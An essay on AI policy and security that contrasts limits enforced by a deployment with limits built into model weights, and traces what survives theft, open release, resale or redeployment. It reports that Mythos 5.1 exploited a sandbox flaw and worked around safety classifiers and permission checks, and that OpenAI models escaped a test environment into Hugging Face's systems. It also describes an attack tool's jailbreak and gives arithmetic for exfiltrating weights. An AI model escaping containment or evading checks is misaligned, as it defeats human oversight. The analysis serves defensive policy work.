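# Limits on an AI Deployment and Limits on the Model Itself

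## The model, the deployment and what a limit on each promises

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a long list of numbers that a developer sets by training. People limit such models in two places. They can put limits on the machines and services that run the model, for example by capping computing time, blocking internet access or filtering out certain answers. They can also try to put limits into the weights, by shaping what the model is able or willing to do. Someone who uses a chatbot on a company's website is subject to both kinds of limit and has no reason to tell them apart. The difference matters when the weights leave the company's machines, because a thief, a buyer or a member of the public who obtains the file gets the weights without the limits on those machines.

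Campaigners now ask lawmakers to ban AI systems whose capabilities cannot be shown to have a limit. A company could respond by building a model that stays within its limits even when outsiders run it or, much more easily, by running its model on a well-guarded server.

### Weights, copies and fine-tuning

Developers train a model in stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude products describes a typical process. The company first pretrained the model on a mix of web text, other datasets and text from other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. In pretraining, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Training produces a very large file that can be copied like any other. The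 model artifact is that file together with the few others a computer needs to run it.

An operator runs the model by loading its weights onto specialised chips. The software turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the weights and gets a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights normally stay the same while the model runs. Each running copy is called an instance, and an operator with enough chips can run thousands of instances from one file of weights.

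The weights alone cannot browse the web, run a command or remember yesterday's conversation. Surrounding software (often called scaffolding, or a harness) adds these abilities by passing the model's output to tools and feeding the results back in. A deployment is the weights running on particular machines under a particular operator, with that operator's tools, permissions, filters and quotas. An infrastructure limit is a restriction that the deployment's machines or services enforce. The operator may be the developer who trained the model, a cloud company or a customer.

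Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone with the weights, some chips and some examples can do it, including for purposes the developer never had in mind. Fine-tuned models, compressed versions and mergers of two models are all derivative models. A rival can also make a derivative without the weights through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation as an industrial business that often runs through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that someone can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards.

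Most commercial customers send text to a company's servers and get text back. The company keeps custody, meaning exclusive technical control over every usable copy of the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up custody by publishing the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A developer also loses custody if someone steals a usable copy.

The large developers already plan for the two problems separately. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared their safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In every policy it studied, the developer promised to protect the weights of more dangerous models from theft and to apply safety measures to the deployment. The deployment measures only restrain people who use the model through the company's servers, so security is the only protection against someone running their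 own copy, and it no longer helps once the weights have been stolen.

### The demand for bounded systems

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out a blunt version of the legal demand. The campaign group wants national regulators to license advanced AI and enforce four outright prohibitions. Three concern superintelligence, escape from a designated environment, and AI systems that improve other AI systems. The fourth, "No Unbounded AIs", would bar anyone from developing or deploying an AI system without a safety case, which ControlAI explains as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". The prohibitions would apply even to models too small to need a licence. A regulator could punish a breach by withdrawing licences, deleting the developer's AI systems or pursuing a criminal case.

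The same condition, the absence of unbounded AIs, appears in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), a longer plan for avoiding human extinction from AI. The plan proposes a set of conditions that any adequate response must satisfy, along with policies to enforce them.

ControlAI refers to "AI systems" without saying whether a system is the model file alone or the file as deployed. The word "developed" suggests the file, since a developer finishes the weights before any public deployment exists. "Won't use" suggests the deployment. A model can have a dangerous ability and never use it because a filter, a monitor or its own training stops it, and filters are part of the deployment. Deletion is also an odd remedy if copies have already spread, because the regulator can delete only the copies it can find.

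Requiring a "safety case" does not necessarily limit the model everywhere it runs. The term comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where it usually means a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. An engineer who certifies a pump for fresh water, for example, makes no claim about its safety with acid. If lawmakers adopted this definition unchanged, a developer could comply with a safety case for its own data centre, which would no longer apply once the weights ran anywhere else.

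An AI safety case can make an argument about the model itself or about a particular deployment of it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer may argue that its systems are unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop them, that they are trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for them. The inability argument covers "any realistic setting", so it largely still applies when the model is deployed elsewhere, whereas the control argument applies only where the controls are in place.

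A more careful attempt to define boundedness comes from the research group Convergence Analysis. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz defines an Unbounded AI as a system whose capabilities nobody can justifiably bound tightly enough to rule out catastrophe. Because the bounds must be justified, a harmless system can still count as unbounded if nobody can show that it is harmless.

A Bounded AI, by contrast, can have large effects within a chosen domain while its effects elsewhere stay small. Mateusz hopes for a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems strong enough to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence but too weak, in the relevant respects, to escape control. His test requires the developer to specify how large the system's effects can get and how reliably people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. The system is bounded if this specification is enough to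 infer that the deployment will not cause unacceptable damage.

His example of an automated drug-research assistant combines limits on the deployment with limits on the model. In the laboratory, a trustworthy outside party, either a person or an automated system that is not an AI, must check every proposed experiment before it goes ahead. The model itself should be poor at modelling human psychology and lack the computer engineering skills to copy itself out of the laboratory. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the checks, but it would still have those gaps in its abilities.

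Mateusz is aware of the problem and separates the properties of the model from those of the "joint system", noting that scaffolding can expand a model's capabilities while monitoring can shrink them. He cares about the joint system because it produces the effects. In a footnote he also asks how stable a bound would be if the context changed or people modified the system. That is the right question to ask about weights that have left their original deployment, but his four-entry test does not answer it because the test concerns a deployment.

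### The two bounds, stated exactly

In this section, w is the model's weights, E is the environment in which they run (machines, tools, filters, permissions, quotas) and b is the limit. The limit might be a score on a test of hacking skill, or a description such as "gives no meaningful help with making a known chemical weapon". H(w, E) is the most dangerous result anyone can get from w in E, using any input that E lets through.

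A **deployment bound** is the claim that

H(w, E) ≤ b, for as long as the operator keeps E in force.

An **artifact bound** needs one more quantity, a budget c, which covers whatever a holder of the file could spend on changing it: money, computing time, data, skilled labour. Let M(w, c) be the set of all weights that a holder could make from w for c or less. The set includes w itself, because leaving the file alone costs nothing. The claim is then that

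H(w′, E′) ≤ b, for every environment E′ and every w′ in M(w, c).

The two claims can share the same w and b. The deployment bound ranges over inputs, for one environment and one set of weights. The artifact bound also ranges over environments and modified weights.

An artifact bound therefore implies the matching deployment bound, because E′ can be the operator's own environment and w′ can be the unmodified weights. The converse is false. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but the operator's filter catches every such answer. The deployment bound holds, but the same weights give the answer when run without the filter, so the artifact bound is false even at a budget of zero.

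Two clauses in the artifact bound need care, or nothing could satisfy it. One is the budget; without a stated budget, the bound has almost no content. M(w, c) grows with c, and a holder who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch can reach almost any weights, including ones not derived from w. The bound then fails for reasons unrelated to the file. To be useful, the budget must be lower than the price of getting the same capability another way. That price tends to fall over time, so a bound that is useful one year may be of little use a few years later.

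The other clause, "every environment", literally includes an environment that already contains another, more dangerous model, where H exceeds the limit whatever w is. It is more sensible to count only what the weights add, by comparing an environment that has them with the same environment without them.

A deployment bound on a capable model is partly a claim about the model, because the bound holds only "for as long as the operator keeps E in force". The operator must keep the filters running and the permissions restricted, and the model must be unable to get around them. Mateusz argues the same about his joint systems, where outside controls work only if the model is too weak, along certain dimensions, to circumvent them. This is a concern with current models. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated software environment meant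 to contain it, and read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low in severity. Through internal monitoring, it also found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal apart from the user's task.

An operator can test a deployment limit in the environment it actually runs, watch what users do, and patch the filter when it fails. An artifact bound is disproved by a single fine-tuning recipe or piece of scaffolding that gets the model past it, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer.

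### One set of weights, two products

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anybody can buy access to Fable, while Mythos is for vetted organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of them for Mythos.

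The method dates from the previous generation, which the company released in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the Fable 5 service passed certain risky questions about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic calls this layer a configuration overlay, separate from the weights, that it applies while the model runs. In version 5.1, Anthropic still redirects life sciences research questions to its Opus models, along with requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests.

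Fable and Mythos have the same weights, w in the notation above, but there are at least two environments, and the one for Fable contains other language models. Because the weights are shared, the claim "Fable 5.1 will not do this" can only be a deployment bound.

In its risk assessment, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. Let b be "gives no meaningful help with making a known weapon". Fable's safeguards are meant to enforce roughly this limit, and perhaps they do; Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards). But the CB-1 judgement already rules out b as an artifact bound, because the weights could give such help without any modification. Anthropic also judges, with some uncertainty,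 that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. That looks more like a claim about the artifact, but it describes the model in its present form and does not cover what a well-funded holder of the weights might add by fine-tuning.

Even the name "Mythos 5.1" covers more than one environment. Anthropic writes in its summary that Mythos has "more permissive safeguards", and in the chapter on testing that it "has no safeguards". Most likely, vetted customers get a relaxed set of safeguards, while the testers often had none. A developer can also change the environment after launch. Anthropic has updated the biology safeguards on the older Fable 5, which it still sells under the same name. Those safeguards now trigger 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions than they did in June.

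### One model, two harnesses

In the Fable case, the environment held a capability down, but an environment can also raise one. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to safety. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal by exploring. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

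The Standard harness is deliberately minimal. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. ARC Prize reports the two results separately because it considers them answers to different questions.

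The headline figures also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. The foundation ran both harnesses at six settings, which allows a fairer comparison. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, and the run cost about $26,100 in the first and about $17,300 in the second. The gap in scores was widest at low effort, where Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result in the Standard one.

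At equal effort, changing the harness raised the model's score by between 36 and 81 percentage points. Suppose a regulator had set the bound b at 70% on this test and certified the model because it scored well below that in the Standard harness. Another operator could then have exceeded the bound with the same model by changing the harness. A spending quota would not have prevented this, because the change also made every run cheaper.

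Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on the condensing of long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with its finding. In a third harness, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize asks readers to treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

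A measurement in one environment shows the least the weights can do elsewhere, but a limit on the model itself requires knowing the most they can do. It is uncertain how far the game results carry over to dangerous skills. The games are closed and deterministic, and better note-keeping won't give a model knowledge about pathogens that it lacks. My guess is that long tasks with many steps, such as breaking into a network, are more like the games than a single chemistry question is. A thief could also use the better harness, since anyone who runs the weights can see all of the model's reasoning and keep as much of it as they like.

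### A refusal inside the weights

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. They reward refusals during post-training, which adjusts the weights until the model usually refuses. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on malicious coding and computer-use requests, for example, and found that it refused them about as often as recent Claude models did. This kind of limit is stored in the weights, so a thief who copies them also copies the limit.

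A trained refusal is part of the model, but that is not enough to make it an artifact bound. The first requirement is that the limit hold in every environment, and refusals vary with the setting. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its consumer website, the safety instructions that the operator places ahead of each conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests, but another operator can leave those instructions out or write different ones.

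The definition also requires the limit to survive modification, and whether it does is more doubtful. The International Center for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* warns that current methods "often suppress rather than eliminate dangerous capabilities". A model that declines to explain something may still contain the explanation. Developers rely on this themselves. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its model, without safeguards, and used it in a test of automated influence campaigns. It scored in the range that the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation, though Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the targets were simulated people. The existence of such a version does not prove that an outsider could easily turn the refusing weights into compliant ones. How much effort that takes is an empirical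 question, and published attempts to make it harder have had mixed success.

We can include cost in the definition by letting r be the least that a holder must spend to push the model past b, in the environment that suits them best. The artifact bound then holds for budgets below r and fails for budgets of r or more. For a filter on the operator's server, r is about zero once someone has the weights, because the filter doesn't come with them. For a trained refusal, r is the cost of the cheapest fine-tuning run or prompt that defeats it. For an ability the model never learned, r is the cost of teaching it, which could be much higher. Tamper resistance is a measure of r, and it makes the artifact bound a matter of degree, whereas a list of safeguards can only record that a refusal is present.

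The two proposals treat a trained refusal differently. A developer could offer one to ControlAI's regulator as part of its argument that the AI "won't use" a dangerous capability, and that argument might be reasonable for a model guarded on the developer's own servers. The same refusal counts for less under the Bounded AI definition, which requires an upper bound on the capability itself. A refusal that someone can train away does not remove the capability.

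## What remains of the limits after theft, open release, resale or redeployment

A limit on a deployment lasts only as long as an operator maintains the environment that imposes it, and most safeguards on commercial AI products are part of that environment. When the weights run elsewhere, whether each safeguard survives depends on who enforced it and whether that party still has a machine, an account or a contract to enforce it with.

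A model can end up running elsewhere in four main ways: someone steals the weights, the developer publishes them, the developer sells or licenses them to another operator, or the owner moves them to a different environment of its own. Theft removes almost every safeguard at once, while an owner who moves a model could keep all the safeguards but often has reasons not to.

### Who enforces each limit

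Compute quotas and spending caps limit how much a user can get out of the model. A compute quota may be set in requests per minute, for instance. The operator's servers count the requests and reject any above the limit, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can set its own limit. With a spending cap, the provider's billing system cuts off the service once charges reach a certain sum. The customer usually picks the sum, so the cap mostly protects against accidents and stolen keys. Quotas also slow down distillation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), recommends limiting the number of queries per credential.

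Network administrators enforce a network block by setting firewalls to refuse connections between the model's machines and some or all of the internet. The block can keep the model's tools from reaching outside systems, and it can slow or stop anyone trying to send the weights out.

Whoever runs the harness controls the tool permissions, because the harness carries out the commands that the model outputs. The developer runs the harness for its own chatbot. A business that buys access through an API (the channel through which one program sends requests to another) normally writes its own harness and picks the tools. The developer then has no direct control over the tools, even though it still holds the weights and every request passes through its servers.

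Users need a key to reach the model, and the model needs keys and passwords to reach a mailbox, a database or a bank account. In each case, the service that checks the credential enforces the limit. A bank's computers, for example, check the password no matter who is running the model.

Input and output filters run alongside the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. They require some extra computing from the operator on every request. An operator can switch them off, and Anthropic reserved the right to do so if it decided the model did not need this level of protection.

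Logging does not stop abuse by itself, but it lets the operator look for abuse afterward. Anthropic runs slower classifiers on past conversations to find jailbreaks that got through the live filters, then trains new filters on similar examples. If the operator finds an abusive customer, it can suspend the account, though the customer may come back under another name.

Whoever controls the machines decides whether to shut the model down. That may be the operator, the owner of the data centre or a government that can give either of them orders. A shutdown stops only the instances on those machines.

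All of these limits consist of software, settings or records outside the weights file, so copying the file copies none of them.

### Theft

Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research, while running a stolen one takes very little. According to RAND, a thief needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the calculation), which they might be able to infer from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so 750,000 words would cost less than five dollars.

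After a theft, the thief's resources set the limits instead of the operator's rules. Compute is limited by the number of chips the thief can get, and spending by the thief's budget. The thief chooses the tools and network connections, and has little reason to pay for a classifier that blocks the answers they want. The developer receives no logs, has no account to suspend and can't find the machines to shut them down.

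Credential checks are a partial exception. Outside services still require credentials, and a thief who takes only the model does not get the ones it used in its old deployment. But these checks protect only the services that run them. The thief can still ask the model how to make a weapon, or give it other credentials.

Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse depend on its security. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed theft of the weights among the ways someone could get sustained help from the model despite the filters, but considered this unlikely.

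RAND tried to make such judgements more systematic. It interviewed more than thirty experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
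| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic incident response |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders | Copy-resistant software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
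| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed institutions | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. RAND calls the measures rough benchmarks and does not guarantee that a company that adopts them will reach the corresponding level. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. An important difficulty is that a commercial model has to be online, while the strongest protection is to disconnect it.

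The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far companies have progressed since, because the companies don't publish their security levels. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls in 2025, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, but aimed them mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. In a talk called *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps doing some SL4 work.

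Several groups are now trying to make SL5 possible. Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, proposed a national programme for this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The SL5 Task Force is working on a technical standard with more than 50 participants from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data centres and national security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. These efforts might greatly reduce the chance of theft, but they leave open whether security could replace a limit on the model.

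Attackers may also try to steal the knowledge used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to research methods and design know-how. Know-how is harder to isolate than weights, which are a single digital object, because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. A rival with enough chips could use it to train a similar model without the original weights, so even perfect security for the weights would not contain the capability.

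On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. As *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan a week later. Like the other best-known leaks, this one did not involve a sophisticated attack on the developer. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so there was no central server to switch off. Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing software and models, and Meta filed takedown requests. After one notice from Meta (2023), GitHub took action against a network of 403 repositories. This made the model harder to find but did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

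Two US senators complained in June 2023 that anybody could use Meta's LLaMA model "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In their letter, which the office also published, they contrasted LLaMA with centralised models, whose operators can adapt to abuse.

The French developer Mistral lost control of a model in January 2024. Its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, VentureBeat reported. A watermark can help trace a leak but does not prevent anyone from running the copy. According to The Decoder, the leaked version matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early user tests.

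In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders. RAND cites these two incidents as the known irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, though it qualifies one of them with "arguably". The public record probably understates the problem, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

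### How much time an outbound cap buys

One defence uses the size of the weights. If N is the number of parameters, q the number of bits used to store each one and v the speed of the connection in bits per second, then sending the file takes

t = Nq / v seconds.

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte. A thief needs about 2.2 hours to send it at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

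The slower speed makes a big difference because a transfer lasting three months gives the security team many chances to notice it, while a thief with a fast connection could finish overnight, before anyone has investigated the alert. For comparison, the largest LLaMA model would be 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and transferring it at 1 gigabit per second would take about 17 minutes.

Anthropic introduced preliminary caps on outbound traffic in 2025. Its systems look for unusual bandwidth use and can block suspicious transfers. The company hopes to lower the caps until a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before being caught, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network.

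The 93-day estimate is optimistic. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would halve the time, probably with some loss of quality. If the cap applied to each connection separately, a thief with ten connections would need just over nine days. A cap on network traffic also wouldn't stop someone from entering the building and carrying out a disk.

A cap on total traffic must be high enough to let the company's legitimate traffic through. A service that answers 100,000 people at the same time, sending each of them ten words a second at six bytes per word, needs about 48 megabits per second for the answers alone. At that speed, a thief could copy the trillion-parameter file in less than two days, so the defenders also need some way to recognise weights disguised as ordinary answers. If they could reliably notice when 1% of the traffic was not real answers, a thief staying below that threshold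 would need more than six months.

This may be why RAND's experts argued so much about limits on output. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems, since an internal research model with a few dozen users needs far less outbound traffic than a popular chatbot.

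A cap on outbound traffic only protects weights that haven't left the developer's network. Once a thief has a complete copy, even lowering the cap to zero has no effect on that copy, and the thief can send it to others at any speed.

### Stolen access leaves the host in charge

People can also gain unauthorized access to a model without obtaining its weights. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users. One worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, partly from information hackers had obtained in an earlier breach of another firm. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

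Anthropic could still end this access by changing credentials or shutting down the service, neither of which would work on a stolen copy. But it first had to know about the intruders, who had reportedly been using the model since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Criminals now do this on a large scale, and security companies call it LLMjacking. In summer 2026, Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the operators of one attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, apparently believing a real model would carry them out. The instructions told the model to find vulnerable systems, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, over as many as 100,000 steps without asking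 a person for approval.

The honeypot received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find models, try stolen keys or locate exposed configuration files, so the total is not a count of attacks carried out by AI. The traffic suggests that an unprotected model will soon be noticed.

Some limits still apply when an attacker uses stolen access. The owner of the model or the account pays for the computing, so a spending cap would limit both the owner's loss and the attacker's use. A commercial provider's filters also remain in place, which is presumably why the attackers included a jailbreak that described reading secret files as ordinary development work and told the model to play a companion devoted to its user. Tool permissions offered less protection because the attackers supplied around 74 tool definitions of their own. The provider can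 suspend the account, but this also cuts off the victim, and the attacker can move to another account.

An intruder who loses access to one host can try many others. Sysdig, a security company, cites independent researchers who found about 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. Someone who breaks into one of these servers has to deal only with its owner, who may never read the logs, and not with a commercial provider. In January 2026, Techzine reported on a marketplace that resold unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers at a discount. Security companies profit from alarm about such attacks, but even if their estimates are too high, a host can cut off an intruder only from its own machines.

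### Open release

A developer that publishes its model's weights voluntarily gives up control of them to everyone at once. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that such a release has "no undo button". If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can delete its own download page but not other people's copies. RAND similarly notes that guarding particular copies has no security value once the model is public.

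The developer can still set quotas, filter answers, keep logs and suspend accounts on any service where it runs the model itself. It can also release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and some users may keep the old version because it refuses fewer requests.

A licence gives the developer some legal control over the copies. It may forbid weapons research or military use, and a company that wants to avoid lawsuits may well comply. To enforce the licence, the developer must learn of the violation, identify the user and sue in a court whose orders the user will obey. Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce and cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

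Meta could do little in response to that story. It said that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy. In November 2024, Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* reported that Meta hadn't answered when asked how and how often it enforced its terms, and that the journalist had found no public case of enforcement. This evidence concerns only one developer, and Meta may have settled some cases privately. But newer developers face the same obstacle, since their weights also run on computers they cannot inspect.

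A filter published with the weights limits only the deployments whose operators install it. Meta offered a "safety layer" for its Llama models as an optional download. A responsible business might install it and would then have a real deployment limit, but someone who wants the forbidden answers would leave it out.

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release. For open-weight models, it encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

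Escaping the developer's limits can also help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack logs from an intrusion into its own systems. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and any leaked passwords inside the company.

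Z.ai did not have to approve the work and could not have stopped it by suspending an account. An attacker running GLM 5.2 would have had the same freedom. *Beyond the Binary* did not find widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as of mid-2025, but it warns against treating this as evidence of safety. An open release may still be worth the risk, but the developer has to decide that before release, based on what the weights can do without its help.

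### Resale

The developer keeps much more control in some resale arrangements than in others, depending mainly on whether the buyer gets a copy of the weights or only the right to send requests to someone else's copy.

When a reseller passes its customers' requests on to the developer, the developer's filters and quotas still work, but the developer may see only a single account with a great many requests. It might not know which customer sent each request, so it has to either rely on the reseller to suspend individual customers or cut off the reseller altogether. If a cloud company runs the model on its own machines instead, the two companies have to agree on who operates the filters and who reads the logs. The developer can demand safeguards in the contract, but the cloud company's engineers control the servers.

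With an on-premises licence, the customer runs the model in its own data centre. Hospitals, banks and armed forces may want this because their data stays on site. RAND treats it as a separate environment in which developers need to protect their weights. The customer enforces almost every limit in the inventory and is also responsible for guarding the weights. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends secure servers, access restricted by role and encryption for deployed weights. Encryption tied to particular hardware might let a customer run the model without being able to copy it, but under an ordinary licence the developer relies on the customer's honesty and competence.

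Mistral's leak came from a customer's employee, and the risk of such a leak grows with the number of customers. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With n customers, the chance of at least one leak per year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 40% for 50 customers. Since one leak is enough to let the weights spread, a developer with many careful customers may face a higher risk than a developer with a single careless customer.

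A licence may give the developer the right to end it and have the customer delete its copies of the model. This is the closest commercial equivalent to a recall. An honest customer will comply, but deleting one copy doesn't prove that there isn't another on a backup disk. The developer can ask for certificates of deletion and inspections, which make cheating more difficult and easier to punish.

When a whole company or its assets are sold, the original developer may no longer exist to object to what the buyer does. The buyer might at first run the same weights in the same data centre with the same filters, but it can then change that environment as it likes, subject to the law and the terms of the sale. The people who understood the filters may have left, and a safety policy that the old company adopted voluntarily does not necessarily bind the new owner.

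Independent hosts of the same open model are similar to resellers, except that they don't need the developer's cooperation. Each one downloads the weights and sells access on its own terms. One may filter questions about weapons, another may filter nothing but spam. If host i runs the weights w in environment Eᵢ, then someone who can choose among the hosts can get

maxᵢ H(w, Eᵢ),

the most dangerous result available from any of them. Adding another careful host never lowers this maximum, while a single careless one can raise it. If nineteen hosts out of twenty suspend an abusive user, that user can go to the twentieth. Regulators could require every host in their country to keep certain filters, which might stop casual users, but someone with their own hardware wouldn't need a host.

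### Redeployment by the owner

An owner can also change a model's limits without handing it to anyone. RAND distinguishes between training, research, internal deployment and public API deployment. Once a model is trained, one company may use the same weights in the other three. The public service might have strict filters and no access to the company's own code, while employees might use the same model with fewer filters, more tools and valuable credentials.

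Such differences exist for sensible reasons. Researchers need to find out what a model can do without its safeguards, and a security team can't test hacking ability if a filter blocks every attempt. But the public product's deployment bound doesn't apply wherever an exemption is in force. Anthropic's 2025 report lists abuse of exemptions for trusted users as a possible way around its filters.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment during an evaluation with reduced safeguards and broke into Hugging Face's systems, ITPro and DW reported. Neither outlet reported that anyone took the weights from OpenAI. A deployment limit can therefore fail even when the developer keeps the weights secure, if the environment doesn't contain the model.

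The owner is in a much better position to respond than the victim of a theft. It can stop the instances, change the credentials, restore the filters and rebuild the environment before using the model again. It can even delete the weights, if it knows where all the copies are. But it cannot undo what the model has already done on other people's computers, and it may not be able to contain data that has leaked.

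The difficulty is that one organisation makes all these decisions. A customer might notice if a public chatbot suddenly lost its filters, but outsiders rarely see what happens in an internal deployment. *Securing AI Model Weights* recommends that even insiders avoid interacting with the model in ways that bypass monitoring or constraints, but a company under pressure to finish an evaluation may not make this a priority.

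### The limits against the four routes

In the table below, "lost" means that the party that enforced the limit can no longer do so. A new holder may still choose to impose a similar one.

| Limit and usual enforcer | Theft | Open release | Resale or licence | Redeployment by the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quota: operator or cloud company | Lost; the thief's chips are the ceiling | Lost for downloaded copies; each host sets its own | Survives if requests still go to the developer; otherwise the new operator decides | Owner must set it again |
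| Spending cap: provider's billing system | Lost | Lost for downloaded copies | Seller of access sets new terms | Owner's internal budget replaces it |
| Network block: network administrator | Lost | Lost | New operator decides when it runs the weights | Owner must rebuild and test it |
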